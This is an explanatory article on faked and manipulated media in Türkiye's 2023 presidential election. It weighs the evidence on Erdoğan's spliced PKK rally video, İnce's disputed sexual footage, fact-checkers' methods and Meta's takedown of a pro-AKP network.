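# Deepfakes and manipulated media in Türkiye's 2023 presidential election

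## The 2023 election and the kinds of faked media at issue

Türkiye elected its president in two rounds in May 2023. The incumbent, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, beat the opposition leader Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu in the second. Two episodes from the campaign made the election part of the international discussion of deepfakes, which are fake recordings of real people made with artificial intelligence. On 7 May Erdoğan showed a rally crowd a doctored video that tied Kılıçdaroğlu to the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. Four days later another candidate, Muharrem İnce, left the race and blamed sexual footage that he called fabricated. People often combine the two episodes into a single story about AI, although the kinds of evidence for them are very different.

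### The candidates and the result

Turkish voters elect their president directly for a five-year term. A candidate who receives more than 50% of the valid votes wins in the first round. Otherwise, the top two candidates meet in a run-off two weeks later. No presidential election had gone to a run-off before 2023. According to DFRLab's *A snapshot of Turkey's information environment prior to the presidential election*, a 2017 referendum abolished the post of prime minister and concentrated executive power in the presidency.

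The ballot listed four names. Erdoğan, president since 2014, ran for the People's Alliance, whose main members were the Justice and Development Party (AKP), in government since 2002, and the far-right Nationalist Movement Party (MHP). Kılıçdaroğlu led the Republican People's Party (CHP) and ran for the Nation Alliance, six opposition parties that promised to restore the parliamentary system. The pro-Kurdish Peoples' Democratic Party (HDP) stayed outside that alliance but endorsed Kılıçdaroğlu. Sinan Oğan, a former MHP member of parliament, had the support of a small nationalist bloc, the ATA Alliance. İnce had been the CHP's candidate in 2018 and had since left to found the Homeland Party.

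The official results appear in the final report of ODIHR (2023), the office that observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE):

| Candidate | Main backers | 14 May | 28 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | AKP, MHP | 27,133,849 (49.52%) | 27,834,589 (52.18%) |
| Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu | CHP, İyi Party | 24,595,178 (44.88%) | 25,504,724 (47.82%) |
| Sinan Oğan | ATA Alliance | 2,831,239 (5.17%) | – |
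| Muharrem İnce | Homeland Party | 235,783 (0.43%) | – |

Erdoğan missed a first-round win by about 264,000 votes. İnce's name was still on the ballot, because Turkish law has no procedure for a candidate who withdraws, and 235,783 people voted for him. Erdoğan would still have fallen short if he had received all of those votes. Oğan then backed Erdoğan, who won the run-off by 2.33 million votes.

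No candidate publicly disputed the outcome. Klimek, Aykaç and Thurner (2023), in *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election*, searched the ballot-box data for statistical traces of fraud. They estimated that lopsided swings, mostly in places with one or two ballot boxes, gave Erdoğan 342,000 excess votes in the run-off, about a seventh of his winning margin.

### The PKK, and why a link to it hurts

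The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) is a militant group that Abdullah Öcalan founded in 1978 on Marxist-Leninist ideas. It took up arms against the Turkish state in 1984 to win an independent Kurdish state, but later sought Kurdish rights and limited autonomy instead (RNZ, 2025). More than 40,000 people have died in the conflict. Türkiye, the United States and the European Union all list the PKK as a terrorist organisation. The conflict was recent history for voters in 2023. CSIS's *Examining Extremism* reports at least 6,000 deaths since 2015, including 600 civilians and 1,300 members of the state security forces.

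In May 2025, two years after the election, the PKK announced that it would disarm and disband. On 10 August 2026 parliament passed a legal framework for the process by 468 votes to 88, according to Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). Erdoğan's alliance and the pro-Kurdish party in parliament both voted for it, which would have been hard to imagine during the 2023 campaign. The law took effect on 18 August. Its measures apply only once the security agencies establish that the group has given up its weapons and the National Security Council confirms this, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026).

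In March 2021 prosecutors had asked the Constitutional Court to dissolve the HDP over alleged ties to the PKK. The case was still open during the campaign, so the party ran its parliamentary candidates under the name of the Green Left Party. The case also let Kılıçdaroğlu's opponents link him to the PKK, by arguing that the HDP belonged to the PKK and supported him. Ministers made this link publicly. ODIHR records the justice minister's claim, on 27 April, that every vote for the Nation Alliance would "breathe new life into terrorism". Kılıçdaroğlu in turn accused Erdoğan on 18 May of negotiating with terrorists. But Kılıçdaroğlu was probably more exposed to such accusations, since he needed both Kurdish voters and the Turkish nationalists of the İyi Party.

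It is hard to establish how many voters cared about national security. DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, says security weighed on voters more than the economic crisis did, but it cites no survey for this, and in most polls voters named the economy first. *The State of Information Disorder* (2023), a report on false content in the elections from the independent Turkish fact-checking organisation Teyit, makes the more modest claim that national security is among the criteria that matter most to Turkish voters. This is enough to explain why a campaign would want to show a rival next to a PKK commander.

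### Television

Erdoğan's side also controlled most of the media. Reporters Without Borders' *Erdoğan has used his control of the media to rig Turkiye's elections* estimates that the president controls 85% of the national media. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Turkish elections 2023 in the shadow of disinformation* puts the government's share of traditional media at 90%. Both figures are rough estimates, less reliable than the airtime counts for TRT, the state broadcaster.

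The best-known count covers live rally speeches. Duvar English's *State-run network TRT gives Erdoğan 32 hours of coverage* reported that TRT carried 32 hours of Erdoğan's speeches and 32 minutes of Kılıçdaroğlu's from 1 April to 1 May. By 11 May, its news channel, TRT Haber, had carried more than 48 hours of Erdoğan's and the same 32 minutes of Kılıçdaroğlu's, according to Turkish Minute. If the later count is right, TRT Haber broadcast no more of Kılıçdaroğlu's rally speeches live during those ten days of peak campaigning. The numbers came from members of the broadcasting regulator whom Kılıçdaroğlu's own party had nominated, so the source is not neutral.

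ODIHR's own monitoring found a smaller but still large gap. In evening programmes before the first round, TRT's two main channels gave Erdoğan and his alliance 44% and 45% of their political coverage, mainly in a positive tone. Kılıçdaroğlu and his alliance got 28% and 25%, mostly negative. Before the run-off, Erdoğan's share of campaign news rose to 64% on one channel and 73% on the other. The two sets of figures do not really conflict, because TRT aired a good deal of talk about Kılıçdaroğlu but very little of him speaking. The regulator's members timed how long each man spoke to his own crowd, while ODIHR also counted what presenters and rivals said about him.

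Türkiye's Foreign Ministry rejected the observers' criticism as politicised and called the elections free and fair, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye criticizes politicized biased OSCE report on elections*.

Several channels carried Erdoğan's rallies live, so anything he showed the crowd, including any faked media, also reached viewers at home. Kılıçdaroğlu had no comparable airtime to correct it, and Erdoğan declined his repeated invitations to a televised debate.

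### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and the liar's dividend

A *deepfake* is video, audio or an image of a real person that someone has generated or altered with AI. In a deepfake from March 2022, for example, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms.

A *cheapfake* is misleading media made without AI, using ordinary editing such as cutting, splicing or relabelling. In a well-known American case from 2019, an editor slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, so that her speech sounded slurred.

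The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a person gains from being able to plausibly call real footage fake because deepfakes exist. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers told a California court that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance software might be deepfakes, but the judge rejected the argument.

Politicians use "deepfake" loosely for any fake they object to. This causes trouble because a crude splice can do as much damage as a synthetic face, but defending against it takes different tools and perhaps different laws. The third term, "liar's dividend", also needs care because it applies only if the footage is real. A candidate who correctly calls footage forged isn't benefiting from a liar's dividend, and nobody can fairly accuse the candidate of doing so until someone establishes whether the footage is real.

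### How Teyit decides what to check

Much of what is known about false content in this election comes from Teyit, a fact-checking organization active since 2016. Between 1 January and 31 May 2023, it published 201 election-related analyses, of which 151 examined claims circulating on social media and in the press and 50 examined statements by politicians.

Teyit chooses claims of the first kind by reach, importance and urgency. It rates each true, false, mixed or unsubstantiated, and sorts the false ones into seven types, including "manipulation", "fabricated" and "false connection" (a real picture attached to the wrong event). Among politicians, it checks statements by party leaders, spokespeople and others with unusual influence or more than two million Twitter followers, and gives priority to five topics, including the economy and national security.

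Teyit takes up a claim only if open sources, meaning material that any member of the public could consult, can confirm or refute it. It does not cover private conversations or personal accusations between politicians. This rule makes its verdicts easy to check, but it leaves a gap for private recordings, because if no original is public, there is nothing to compare the recording with.

Teyit rated 140 of those 151 claims false, but it had selected claims that looked suspicious, so the 93% rate does not apply to Turkish election content as a whole. Its staff say their method cannot show which politician or party misled the public most. Their engagement figures are minimums because they cover only the posts the staff found.

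Teyit was also a target during the campaign. On election day, the pro-government newspaper Yeni Akit alleged that the founders of Teyit and another fact-checking group had ties to the PKK. This was one of several such reports that DFRLab collected.

### Three things to establish in each case

It helps to keep three questions apart when judging the İnce footage and the rally video.

The strongest evidence of whether an item is authentic comes from *source tracing*, which means finding the original recordings used to make a suspect clip and comparing them with it. Anyone can then see what the editor cut or added. Without the originals, there may be only an accusation and a denial, and one would expect a firm denial whether the clip was fake or was real and embarrassing.

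Showing that a clip is false does not show whether someone used AI to make it. Tracing the clip's sources can sometimes settle this, if all of it turns out to be old footage joined end to end. If no original is found, AI may have been used, but the word "deepfake" in a headline is not evidence that it was.

Whether faked media changed votes is by far the hardest question to answer. Views and shares measure how far a clip spread, but a clip can spread mainly among people who have already made up their minds. To measure an effect, researchers would need to know how voters leaned before and after, and to compare those who saw the clip with similar people who did not. Teyit calls the effect of such content on voters uncertain. To account for Erdoğan's run-off margin on its own, a piece of false content would have had to move nearly 1.2 million people from Kılıçdaroğlu to Erdoğan.

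### Timeline, 2 to 28 May 2023

The dates come from ODIHR, DFRLab and Teyit.

- **2 May:** Kılıçdaroğlu accuses the authorities of online manipulation against his campaign.
- **7 May:** Erdoğan shows the doctored video at a rally in Istanbul.
- **9 May:** First-round voting at polling stations abroad ends.
- **11 May:** İnce withdraws. Kılıçdaroğlu accuses Russia of interference.
- **12 May:** Twenty-nine television stations broadcast the same interview with Erdoğan.
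- **13 May:** Twitter and Facebook restrict some content and accounts in Türkiye.
- **14 May:** First round of the presidential election, and parliamentary election.
- **15 May:** The Supreme Electoral Council announces a run-off.
- **21 May:** Police arrest people over social media posts about İnce.
- **22 May:** Erdoğan speaks about the video on TRT.
- **24 May:** Istanbul prosecutors open an investigation into 34 people over claims about the first-round results.
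- **28 May:** Erdoğan wins the run-off.

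## Muharrem İnce's withdrawal and the sexual footage he called fake

İnce withdrew on 11 May 2023, three days before the first round, and said that someone had faked sexual footage of him. Much of the foreign press then wrote about a deepfake. Almost everything known about the footage comes from İnce, but plenty of independent evidence shows that he was under political pressure to withdraw.

### Pressure to leave the race

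İnce had won 30% of the vote against Erdoğan in 2018 as the CHP's candidate. In 2023 he was also running against the CHP's leader, Kılıçdaroğlu, and many opposition supporters accused him of dividing the anti-Erdoğan vote. Some called him a pawn of the president, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish opposition candidate Muharrem Ince drops out of election race* (2023). Others claimed the AKP was paying him to stay in. Several of his party's parliamentary candidates and provincial members resigned or stood down in support of Kılıçdaroğlu, according to Duvar English's *İnce withdraws from presidential race three days left to elections*.

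The pollster Konda interviewed 3,480 people on 6 and 7 May and put Kılıçdaroğlu at 49.3%, Erdoğan at 43.7%, Oğan at 4.8% and İnce at 2.2%, according to bne IntelliNews' *Big election blow for Erdogan as third candidate Ince abruptly exits contest* (2023). Kılıçdaroğlu seemed to need less than one more point to win outright, and İnce's share was larger than that, which explains the pressure on İnce to withdraw.

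İnce's support had been shrinking for a month. Another pollster, ORC, put it at 7.2% in the second week of April, 4.3% around 1 May and 1.3% on 10 and 11 May. About half of that fall came before May, while the sexual footage seems to have spread only in the last days of his campaign, so it can't explain why his candidacy was failing, though it may explain the timing of his withdrawal.

### The fakes that fact-checkers did settle

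İnce was right that people were spreading fabricated material about him. Teyit lists eight false items about him and his party. It found that the best known, a receipt that appeared to show an AKP member sending him 10 million lira, was forged. That fact-check was the sixth most-read of Teyit's election fact-checks, with 34,838 views.

Four of the eight items concern impostor social media accounts that announced resignations in the names of Homeland Party politicians, mostly on the grounds that the party had "deviated from its goal". Teyit found four such accounts on a single day. Real members were resigning at the time, so the fake announcements would have been easy to believe.

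An altered video also made İnce seem to say that he would support Erdoğan. On 29 April, a Twitter account posted what is probably the same video, presenting it as a recording of his rally in Balıkesir. A second Turkish fact-checker, Doğruluk Payı, rated the claim not credible on 10 May, according to CIMPLE Explorer (2023), a database of fact-checks. Doğruluk Payı had also rejected a claim from early April that İnce had bought his wife a car worth 10 million lira, according to another entry in the database. Teyit's list ends with two smaller items, a misleading count of how often İnce had mentioned the CHP and the AKP in a broadcast and an old remark about Kılıçdaroğlu passed off as new.

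Most of this material suggested that İnce was secretly working for Erdoğan or that his party was falling apart. Teyit counts the altered video among the claims that appear to support Erdoğan's alliance, which makes sense if viewers took it as an endorsement. But the video would also have damaged İnce among voters who wanted Erdoğan gone, so its content alone is not enough to tell which side made it. Most of the material did not require AI, since anyone can forge a receipt or open an account in someone else's name.

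### The statement of 11 May

İnce spoke outside his party's headquarters in Ankara after missing two days of rallies through illness. He said he had seen more in the past 45 days than in the previous 45 years, and mentioned fake receipts and cars he did not own. Duvar English quotes him as saying of the sexual material that someone took an image from "an Israeli porn site and montaged my head". He complained that the police had not found the culprit, that the prosecutor had not acted and that journalists had not covered it. Daily Sabah reported that prosecutors had already announced an investigation earlier that day.

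İnce gave a different reason for leaving. He said he was withdrawing for his country and so that the main opposition would "have no excuses when they lose the elections". He also admitted that his attempt to offer voters a third option had failed. He cited his withdrawal as evidence against the rumour that the palace had bribed him, since the people spreading it had also said that he could not quit. He endorsed nobody and asked each household to give his party one vote in the parliamentary election.

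Even on İnce's own account, the footage was one grievance among several, but the timing suggests it mattered. He had resisted calls to step aside for months, according to The Telegraph's *The Turkish deepfake porn video could change the future of elections* (2023), and withdrew within days of the footage appearing. Most likely, he had little reason to stay in the race with 2% of the vote and a shrinking party, and the footage determined when he left, though only İnce knows how much it influenced him.

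Both rivals expressed sympathy. Kılıçdaroğlu had telephoned İnce late on 10 May and offered him a place in the opposition alliance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Homeland Party leader İnce withdraws from presidential race*. After İnce withdrew, Kılıçdaroğlu asked for his support and wrote "Let us set resentments aside", while Erdoğan said he was sad and wished that İnce had continued, according to DW's *Turkey election candidate drops out, putting Erdogan at risk* (2023). İnce eventually returned to his old party, the CHP, and Gerçek Gündem's *Muharrem İnce'den 'Yüzleşme' Çağrısı* (2026) describes him as a member in June 2026.

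### Whether the footage was fake

Nobody appears to have published a forensic analysis or a fact-check of the footage. It is missing from Teyit's list of false items about İnce, but Teyit takes up only claims it can test against public material. Al-Monitor's *Turkey Elections* (2023) says that the recording "was quickly shown to be a fake", but it does not say who showed this or how, and the rest of the sentence is İnce's own account of the Israeli site. Turkish newspapers also called the tape fake in their headlines without citing an examination.

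İnce's claim was specific enough to test. If the footage came from a pornographic site, the original should show another man in the same scene, and comparing the two videos would settle the question. But İnce did not publicly identify the original, and no one else has done so since.

Without proof of whether the footage was real, İnce's denial carries little weight either way. Public awareness of deepfakes helped him if the footage was real, by making a false denial more believable (the "liar's dividend"), but hurt him if it was fake, because sceptics could dismiss a truthful denial as the excuse any politician would now use. A commentary collected by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, describes the case as a real-time example of this problem for voters.

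The circumstances also support both possibilities. People had already forged a receipt and altered a video to hurt İnce, so another fabrication would fit the pattern. But the sexual footage in an earlier, well-known Turkish political case was apparently real. Deniz Baykal, Kılıçdaroğlu's predecessor as CHP leader, resigned on 10 May 2010, four days after a recording of him appeared online.

Turkish Minute's *Opposition lawmaker denies alleged sex tape, bases claim on disputed forensic report* describes the Baykal video as genuine, although a private forensic company, the National Criminal Bureau (UKB), had compared Baykal's body with that of the man in the video and concluded that they were different people. Critics alleged that UKB lacked the accreditation it claimed. Its lawyer replied that it was the only officially accredited private laboratory of its kind in Türkiye and had supplied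 over 82,000 reports to courts and legal authorities. In 2024 the company declared a recording of another CHP member of parliament a fabrication, which revived the dispute over its reliability. An original video would have been harder to dispute than a commissioned report on the İnce footage, which might have met the same response.

### How the claim turned into a fact

In the passages that newspapers quote directly, İnce refers to a montage, doctored videos and "fake video edits". The word "deepfake" comes from the reporters. The Guardian's *Turkish presidential candidate quits race after release of alleged sex tape* (2023) and bne IntelliNews both wrote, in almost the same words, that he had called the tape a deepfake. He may have used the term elsewhere, but "montage" and "deepfake" do not mean the same thing. An editor can paste a head onto a still image with ordinary software, which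 would make a cheapfake. Replacing a face convincingly throughout a video is more likely to involve AI. The English translations differ on whether İnce was talking about an image or a video.

Some headlines then dropped the attribution. The Guardian kept the word "alleged", and bne IntelliNews put "deepfake" in quotation marks, but the Telegraph's headline had no such qualification. The technology site Fudzilla went furthest with *DeepFake used to kill off Turkish presidential candidate's campaign* (2023), although nobody had established that the footage was made with AI or that it had ended the campaign.

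The timing probably helped, because Erdoğan had shown his doctored video four days earlier and Kılıçdaroğlu publicly warned about deepfakes on the day İnce withdrew, so editors had a ready-made theme. The AI Incident Database's *Muharrem İnce* puts the election under one heading that covers the misrepresentation of several candidates. It uses the terms "alleged" and "purportedly AI-generated", but a reader could still conclude that the İnce footage and the rally video were the same sort of thing.

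### Accusations against Gülenists, the government and Russia

İnce blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric whose movement the Turkish government calls the Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation (FETÖ) and holds responsible for the failed coup of 2016. The movement denies that charge. İnce also said that opposition supporters had shared the material. Binali Yıldırım, a former prime minister and a deputy chair of the AKP, likewise said the campaign against İnce used FETÖ's tactics.

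The evidence for a Gülenist plot is thin. Turkish Minute's *Court rejects indictment on 'sex tape' scandal* traces the theory to a Twitter account that promoted the footage under the name of a former Erdoğan ally. The former ally had recently accused Erdoğan of corruption in videos that an exiled journalist broadcast on YouTube, but said he had no accounts on other platforms. Tuğrulcan Elmas, who researches social media manipulation, pointed out that the account had previously used other names and targeted opposition members, and suspected an AKP operation. The exiled journalist also accused Erdoğan's government, saying it wanted to divide the opposition.

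Most observers expected İnce's exit to help Kılıçdaroğlu, and Istanbul's main share index jumped 6% on the news, so Erdoğan's side had no obvious reason to push İnce out. It might have wanted opposition supporters to fight among themselves, but this is a guess. An account's earlier names are better evidence of who was responsible than a possible motive, though they do not establish who was running it in May 2023 or who made the footage.

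On 2 May, Kılıçdaroğlu accused the Turkish authorities of online manipulation against his campaign. On 11 May, he instead blamed Russia for montages, deepfakes and recordings circulating in Türkiye, and told it to keep its hands off the Turkish state. The Kremlin rejected the accusation the next day. Kılıçdaroğlu said he had evidence but did not publish it. bne IntelliNews also reported speculation that Russia had been promoting İnce on social media to take votes from Kılıçdaroğlu. A Russian effort to keep İnce in the race would be hard to reconcile with a Russian effort to disgrace him, and no public evidence supports either story.

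### The criminal investigation

Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation on 11 May. The following week, police detained 17 people on suspicion of blackmail, threats, forgery of documents, illegally obtaining and spreading personal data, and violation of privacy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *17 suspects detained over fake İnce videotape*. Prosecutors sought four more suspects. Eleven of those in custody went before a judge, and three had been formally arrested by the time Hürriyet Daily News published *Three arrested over fake İnce videotape*. The suspected offences don't show whether the footage was real. Forgery suggests it was fake, but could equally refer to the receipt, and violation of privacy would fit genuine footage.

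Prosecutors later drew up an indictment against two men accused of involvement in spreading the material. They charged one with aiding a terrorist organisation, among other offences, and the other with leading an illegal organisation. The Ankara 19th High Criminal Court sent the indictment back. It found too little evidence to try the men together, no substantial proof of the first man's alleged terrorist connection and no clear description of the alleged criminal acts, Turkish Minute reported.

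The court asked prosecutors for more information and left open the possibility of separate trials. Its decision was neither an acquittal nor a finding about the footage. No later verdict was publicly known by late 2026, so no court is known to have determined who made the material.

### The effect on the vote

İnce's name stayed on the ballot, and voting at polling stations abroad had ended two days before he withdrew. The Supreme Electoral Council said it would still count the overseas votes he had received. His final 0.43% therefore includes both people who voted before he withdrew and people who chose him afterwards. The drop from the 2.2% in Konda's poll suggests that most of his remaining supporters voted for someone else or stayed at home.

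A Metropoll survey, which DW cited that day, indicated that 49% of İnce's supporters might go to Kılıçdaroğlu and 22% to Erdoğan. If İnce would otherwise have received 2.2% of the vote, his withdrawal released about 1.8 points, of which Kılıçdaroğlu would have gained 0.9 and Erdoğan 0.4. That would give Kılıçdaroğlu a net gain of roughly 260,000 votes, about a tenth of Erdoğan's first-round lead of 2.54 million.

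This calculation is rough, and the polls behind it may be unreliable, since Konda overestimated Kılıçdaroğlu by more than four points. But only a very large error would change the conclusion. On the same assumptions, Erdoğan would have received about 49.1% if İnce had stayed in the race, instead of the 49.52% he got, and the election would have gone to a run-off either way.

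## The rally video and the share of false content made with AI

Before the first round, journalists had traced one half of the video that Erdoğan showed in Istanbul on 7 May to an advertisement and found the probable source of the other half. By contrast, no one has produced an original for the İnce footage.

### What the crowd saw

Speaking at the closed Atatürk Airport, Erdoğan told the crowd that the opposition was walking shoulder to shoulder with the PKK and asked whether they would vote for such people, according to Global Voices' *In Turkey, election manipulation abounds ahead of May 14 vote* (2023). He then pointed to a large screen.

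The screen showed what looked like a single campaign advertisement. Kılıçdaroğlu appeared first and said "let's go to the ballot box together". After a few seconds, Murat Karayılan, one of the PKK's founders, replaced him, dressed in uniform and clapping along to the opposition's campaign song. According to DFRLab, Karayılan also says "Let's go", so he would have seemed to be answering Kılıçdaroğlu. Erdoğan told the crowd, "Look, this is very important," according to Duvar English's *President Erdoğan displays montage video to link CHP and PKK* (2023). Turkish Minute reported that he did not mention that the video had been altered.

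The video was part of a longer attack on the opposition. In the same speech, Erdoğan claimed that the opposition had made an agreement with PKK members in Van, a largely Kurdish province where Istanbul's CHP mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, had gone to campaign. That same day, ultranationalists threw stones at İmamoğlu and CHP supporters in Erzurum. Duvar English blamed the violence on the AKP's wider effort to tie the opposition to the PKK.

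### Tracing the two halves

In *Fact check*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, Ünker and Sparrow (2023) traced each half of the video separately. They began with the advertisement, which Kılıçdaroğlu had posted on his verified YouTube channel. His words, the movement of his right arm and the young people behind him match a scene that starts 37 seconds into the advertisement. The rally version is a close-up of that scene, which in full also shows the mayors of Ankara and Istanbul standing beside him.

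They then checked the next shot, which shows two women leaving a building in the advertisement but Karayılan in the rally video. The advertisement contains no footage of him or the PKK. Global Voices gives a slightly different account, in which the original ends with Kılıçdaroğlu's call to vote. DW's version is easier to check because it gives the exact time in the video.

To find the other half, Ünker and Sparrow searched online for similar images of Karayılan in military dress. They found a video that Firat News Agency, a Kurdish outlet, had published with an article on 15 August 2021, almost 21 months before the rally. In it, Karayılan talks about the start of the PKK's armed struggle. This match is less certain than the first, as Ünker and Sparrow say only that the footage "likely" came from this video and don't say which seconds the editor used. Their verdict doesn't depend on it, because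 the advertisement alone shows that someone replaced the two women with a PKK commander.

### Why it was not a deepfake

Several Turkish media outlets had called the video a deepfake, but Ünker and Sparrow concluded that it did not appear to be one. The tracing showed that Kılıçdaroğlu had said those words to a camera and that Karayılan had appeared in uniform. The video misled viewers by playing one recording straight after the other as if they belonged together, which basic editing software can do without using AI to invent a face or a voice. Teyit also classed the video as a cheapfake. Of the Erdoğan statements it checked, Teyit labelled only this one a fabrication.

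Turkish Minute's report on the rally and Elci's (2023) Euronews article, *AI content is meddling in Turkey's election*, both used the word "deepfake". Duvar English called the same clip both a "montage" and a "deepfake" within a few lines. The distinction matters because software that looks for synthetic faces would probably find nothing wrong with this video, and a rule that applied only to AI-made content might not cover it.

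### How the video spread

The video had been public for about a week when Erdoğan showed it at the rally. Yeni Akit, a small Islamist news outlet, ran it on 1 May, according to WIRED's *Deepfakes, Cheapfakes, and Twitter Censorship Mar Turkey's Elections* (2023). Teyit found that it first circulated on social media in early May and that some news sites later carried it under the headline "CHP-Qandil Collaboration", after the mountains in northern Iraq where the PKK has its base. If both accounts are right, a news site published the video almost immediately after it appeared on social media. No public evidence shows who edited it or whether Erdoğan's campaign helped make it.

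Teyit published its check within hours of the rally, but the public paid little attention to the forgery until Erdoğan's campaign played the video again at a later rally. The correction had a modest audience, according to Teyit's own figures. Its tweet about the video had a reach of 337,783, while its tweet about the size of the crowd that day, which Erdoğan had exaggerated as 1.7 million, reached 597,921. On Teyit's website, the crowd-size article drew 44,158 views by the end of May. The article on the video was not among the ten most-read checks of politicians' statements, the tenth of which had 6,587 views.

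Estimates of the video's own audience are much larger and much less certain. Emre Kızılkaya, a researcher who edits the journalism site Journo, told WIRED that pro-government trolls and bots had pushed it to tens of millions of views. WIRED does not explain how Kızılkaya made this estimate, and one person can account for many views. Kızılkaya also said Google was suggesting the false story to people who searched for Kılıçdaroğlu. Erkan Saka, a journalism professor at Istanbul Bilgi University, thought the power of trolls might be overstated, because the mainstream press reaches more people and much of it favours the president. Saka's view seems more plausible for a video that the president presented at a major rally.

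### "Manipulated or not"

On 22 May, six days before the run-off, Erdoğan gave an interview on TRT. Abdülkadir Selvi, a columnist close to the government, said he had not understood Erdoğan's repeated remark that "they filmed videos with them" and asked who had filmed videos with whom. Erdoğan replied that Kılıçdaroğlu had videos with people in Qandil, and added, "Manipulated or not, these video recordings were made," as translated in bianet's *Erdoğan acknowledges Kılıçdaroğlu-PKK video may be fabricated* (2023). Other outlets translated the remark as "it doesn't matter if it's a montage or not".

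Erdoğan's remark was closer to indifference than to the confession many people took it for, since he neither admitted that the video was doctored nor defended it as real. It also does not show what he knew on 7 May, two weeks earlier. The later showings are harder to excuse because Teyit had already published its fact-check.

According to Ünker and Sparrow, Erdoğan insisted that the video's message was true even if someone had manipulated it. He claimed that Kılıçdaroğlu had recorded videos with the PKK. The rally video is not evidence of this, because Kılıçdaroğlu and Karayılan were never in the same recording, and Erdoğan's quoted answer identifies no other. He also claimed that PKK members had supported the opposition with videos. But the footage DW found dates from 2021, long before the campaign, and shows Karayılan talking about the history of the armed struggle.

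PKK leaders may well have preferred Kılıçdaroğlu to a president whose forces were fighting them, and a genuine statement saying so would have supported the second claim. But the video implied that Kılıçdaroğlu had sought their help or promised them something, which such a statement would not have shown. Kılıçdaroğlu and his party repeatedly denied working with the group.

Kılıçdaroğlu had already reposted the rally video and pointed out that it was manipulated. After the interview he posted a clip of Erdoğan's answer with the words "Montajcı sahtekar", which bianet translates as "manipulative charlatan". He added that he was tired of being slandered, but Erdoğan never tired of slandering him. Turkish Minute reported that Fahrettin Altun, the president's communications director, criticised Kılıçdaroğlu for the insult and said the nation would hold anyone who attacked Erdoğan to account.

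### The CHP's complaint and the warnings it reportedly ignored

On 23 May the CHP announced a criminal complaint against Erdoğan for his remarks and against whoever had made and spread the video. The alleged offences included deceiving the people, deliberately spreading misleading information, slander, forgery and inciting hatred, according to Duvar English's *CHP files criminal complaint against Erdoğan over montage video*. Muharrem Erkek, the party's deputy chair for legal and election affairs, argued that Erdoğan's answer on TRT proved he had known the video was fabricated. Erkek also said that Kılıçdaroğlu was the only party leader the PKK had ever tried to assassinate. By late 2026, neither prosecutors nor the party had made any outcome public.

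The party had waited about three weeks after the video first appeared. In July 2023 Altan Sancar, a journalist at the news site Diken, reported that the CHP's campaign team had spotted the video early and warned the leadership that it could reach millions of people. The team wanted well-known party figures to attack it in harsh language, with insults if necessary. According to Duvar English's *CHP ignored warnings about montage video during election campaign*, the leadership answered, "We will do what needs to be done after winning the election."

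This story comes from one journalist, who published it after the defeat, when campaign staff had good reason to blame their managers. It is consistent with the late complaint. But nobody can know whether an early counterattack would have worked, and it could have brought the video to people who had not yet seen it.

### Meta's takedown

Sancar also made a claim about who first spread the video. The claim concerns a network that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed for *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*. Meta uses this term for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts play a central part. It applies the term based on how the accounts behave, regardless of what they post.

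Meta's second-quarter *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) describes three networks that targeted people in Türkiye. One had links to Iran, criticised the AKP and had a small following. The other two supported the AKP and attacked the opposition. Meta connected one to people associated with Turkuaz Gazetesi, an online news outlet, and the other to four social media agencies (Bin945 Creative Works, Skala Medya, TMSC Media and VOMM Creative).

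The agencies' network had 60 Facebook accounts, 37 Pages, two Groups and 20 Instagram accounts. About 1.3 million accounts followed at least one of its Pages, and about 355,000 followed it on Instagram. The network spent about $667,000 on Facebook advertising, mostly in Turkish lira, compared with about $21,000 for the Turkuaz network and $670 for the one linked to Iran. Nimmo and colleagues do not say who paid. They link the network to the agencies, not to the AKP or Erdoğan's campaign.

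The network ran invented brands, each with the same name and logo on several platforms. AI probably helped disguise who was behind them. Some of the fake accounts had profile photos that Meta thinks were made with generative adversarial networks, a type of AI model that can produce realistic portraits of people who don't exist. Meta's description of the Turkish networks doesn't mention the rally video or any AI-made videos of politicians.

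The link to the rally video comes from Sancar, who wrote on 12 October 2023 that an account named Büyük Türkiye ("Great Türkiye") belonged to this network and had been the first to spread the video. Turkish Minute's (2023) report could leave readers thinking Meta had made this claim. Meta's appendix lists Büyük Türkiye among the network's brands, so Sancar had some basis for the connection, but it does not show what that brand posted. Two of the other five brands also have "Büyük Türkiye" in their names, so a matching name alone is weak evidence that it was the same account.

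Meta also doesn't say when it removed the network, though it seems to have done so before the election. If the removal came before the video appeared, only the network's accounts on other platforms, such as Twitter and TikTok, could have spread it. Sancar may be right, but confirming the claim would require the account's exact address and a dated copy of its first post.

### A "deepfake-influenced" election?

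The day after the first round, Fortune's *Turkey's deepfake-influenced election spells trouble* (2023) gave the vote its lasting label. Fortune cited İnce's alleged deepfake, said it was "not the only one out there" and then discussed the rally video. One version of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 544*, which covers both episodes, has the heading "Deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation", without the qualifiers in the current title. The entry collects 22 news reports, including one from Turkish Minute, which called the rally video a deepfake in its headline, and one from DW, which found that it probably wasn't. Counting entries or headlines would therefore overstate AI's role.

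Teyit's files are a better guide to how much of the false content was made with AI. Its staff wrote that during the campaign they had come across cheapfakes "rather than deepfake videos". Their examples include doctored pictures of Kılıçdaroğlu with Fethullah Gülen and with Abdullah Öcalan, the PKK's founder, and one of Stalin making a heart with his hand. According to Arab News' *Disinformation adds dark note to pivotal Turkish election*, Teyit's co-founder Gülin Çavuş likewise said that the methods of spreading disinformation had not changed. This contradicts Elci, who wrote a few days before the vote that many of the claims Teyit had debunked were deepfakes. Teyit's account should carry more weight, since its staff did the checking.

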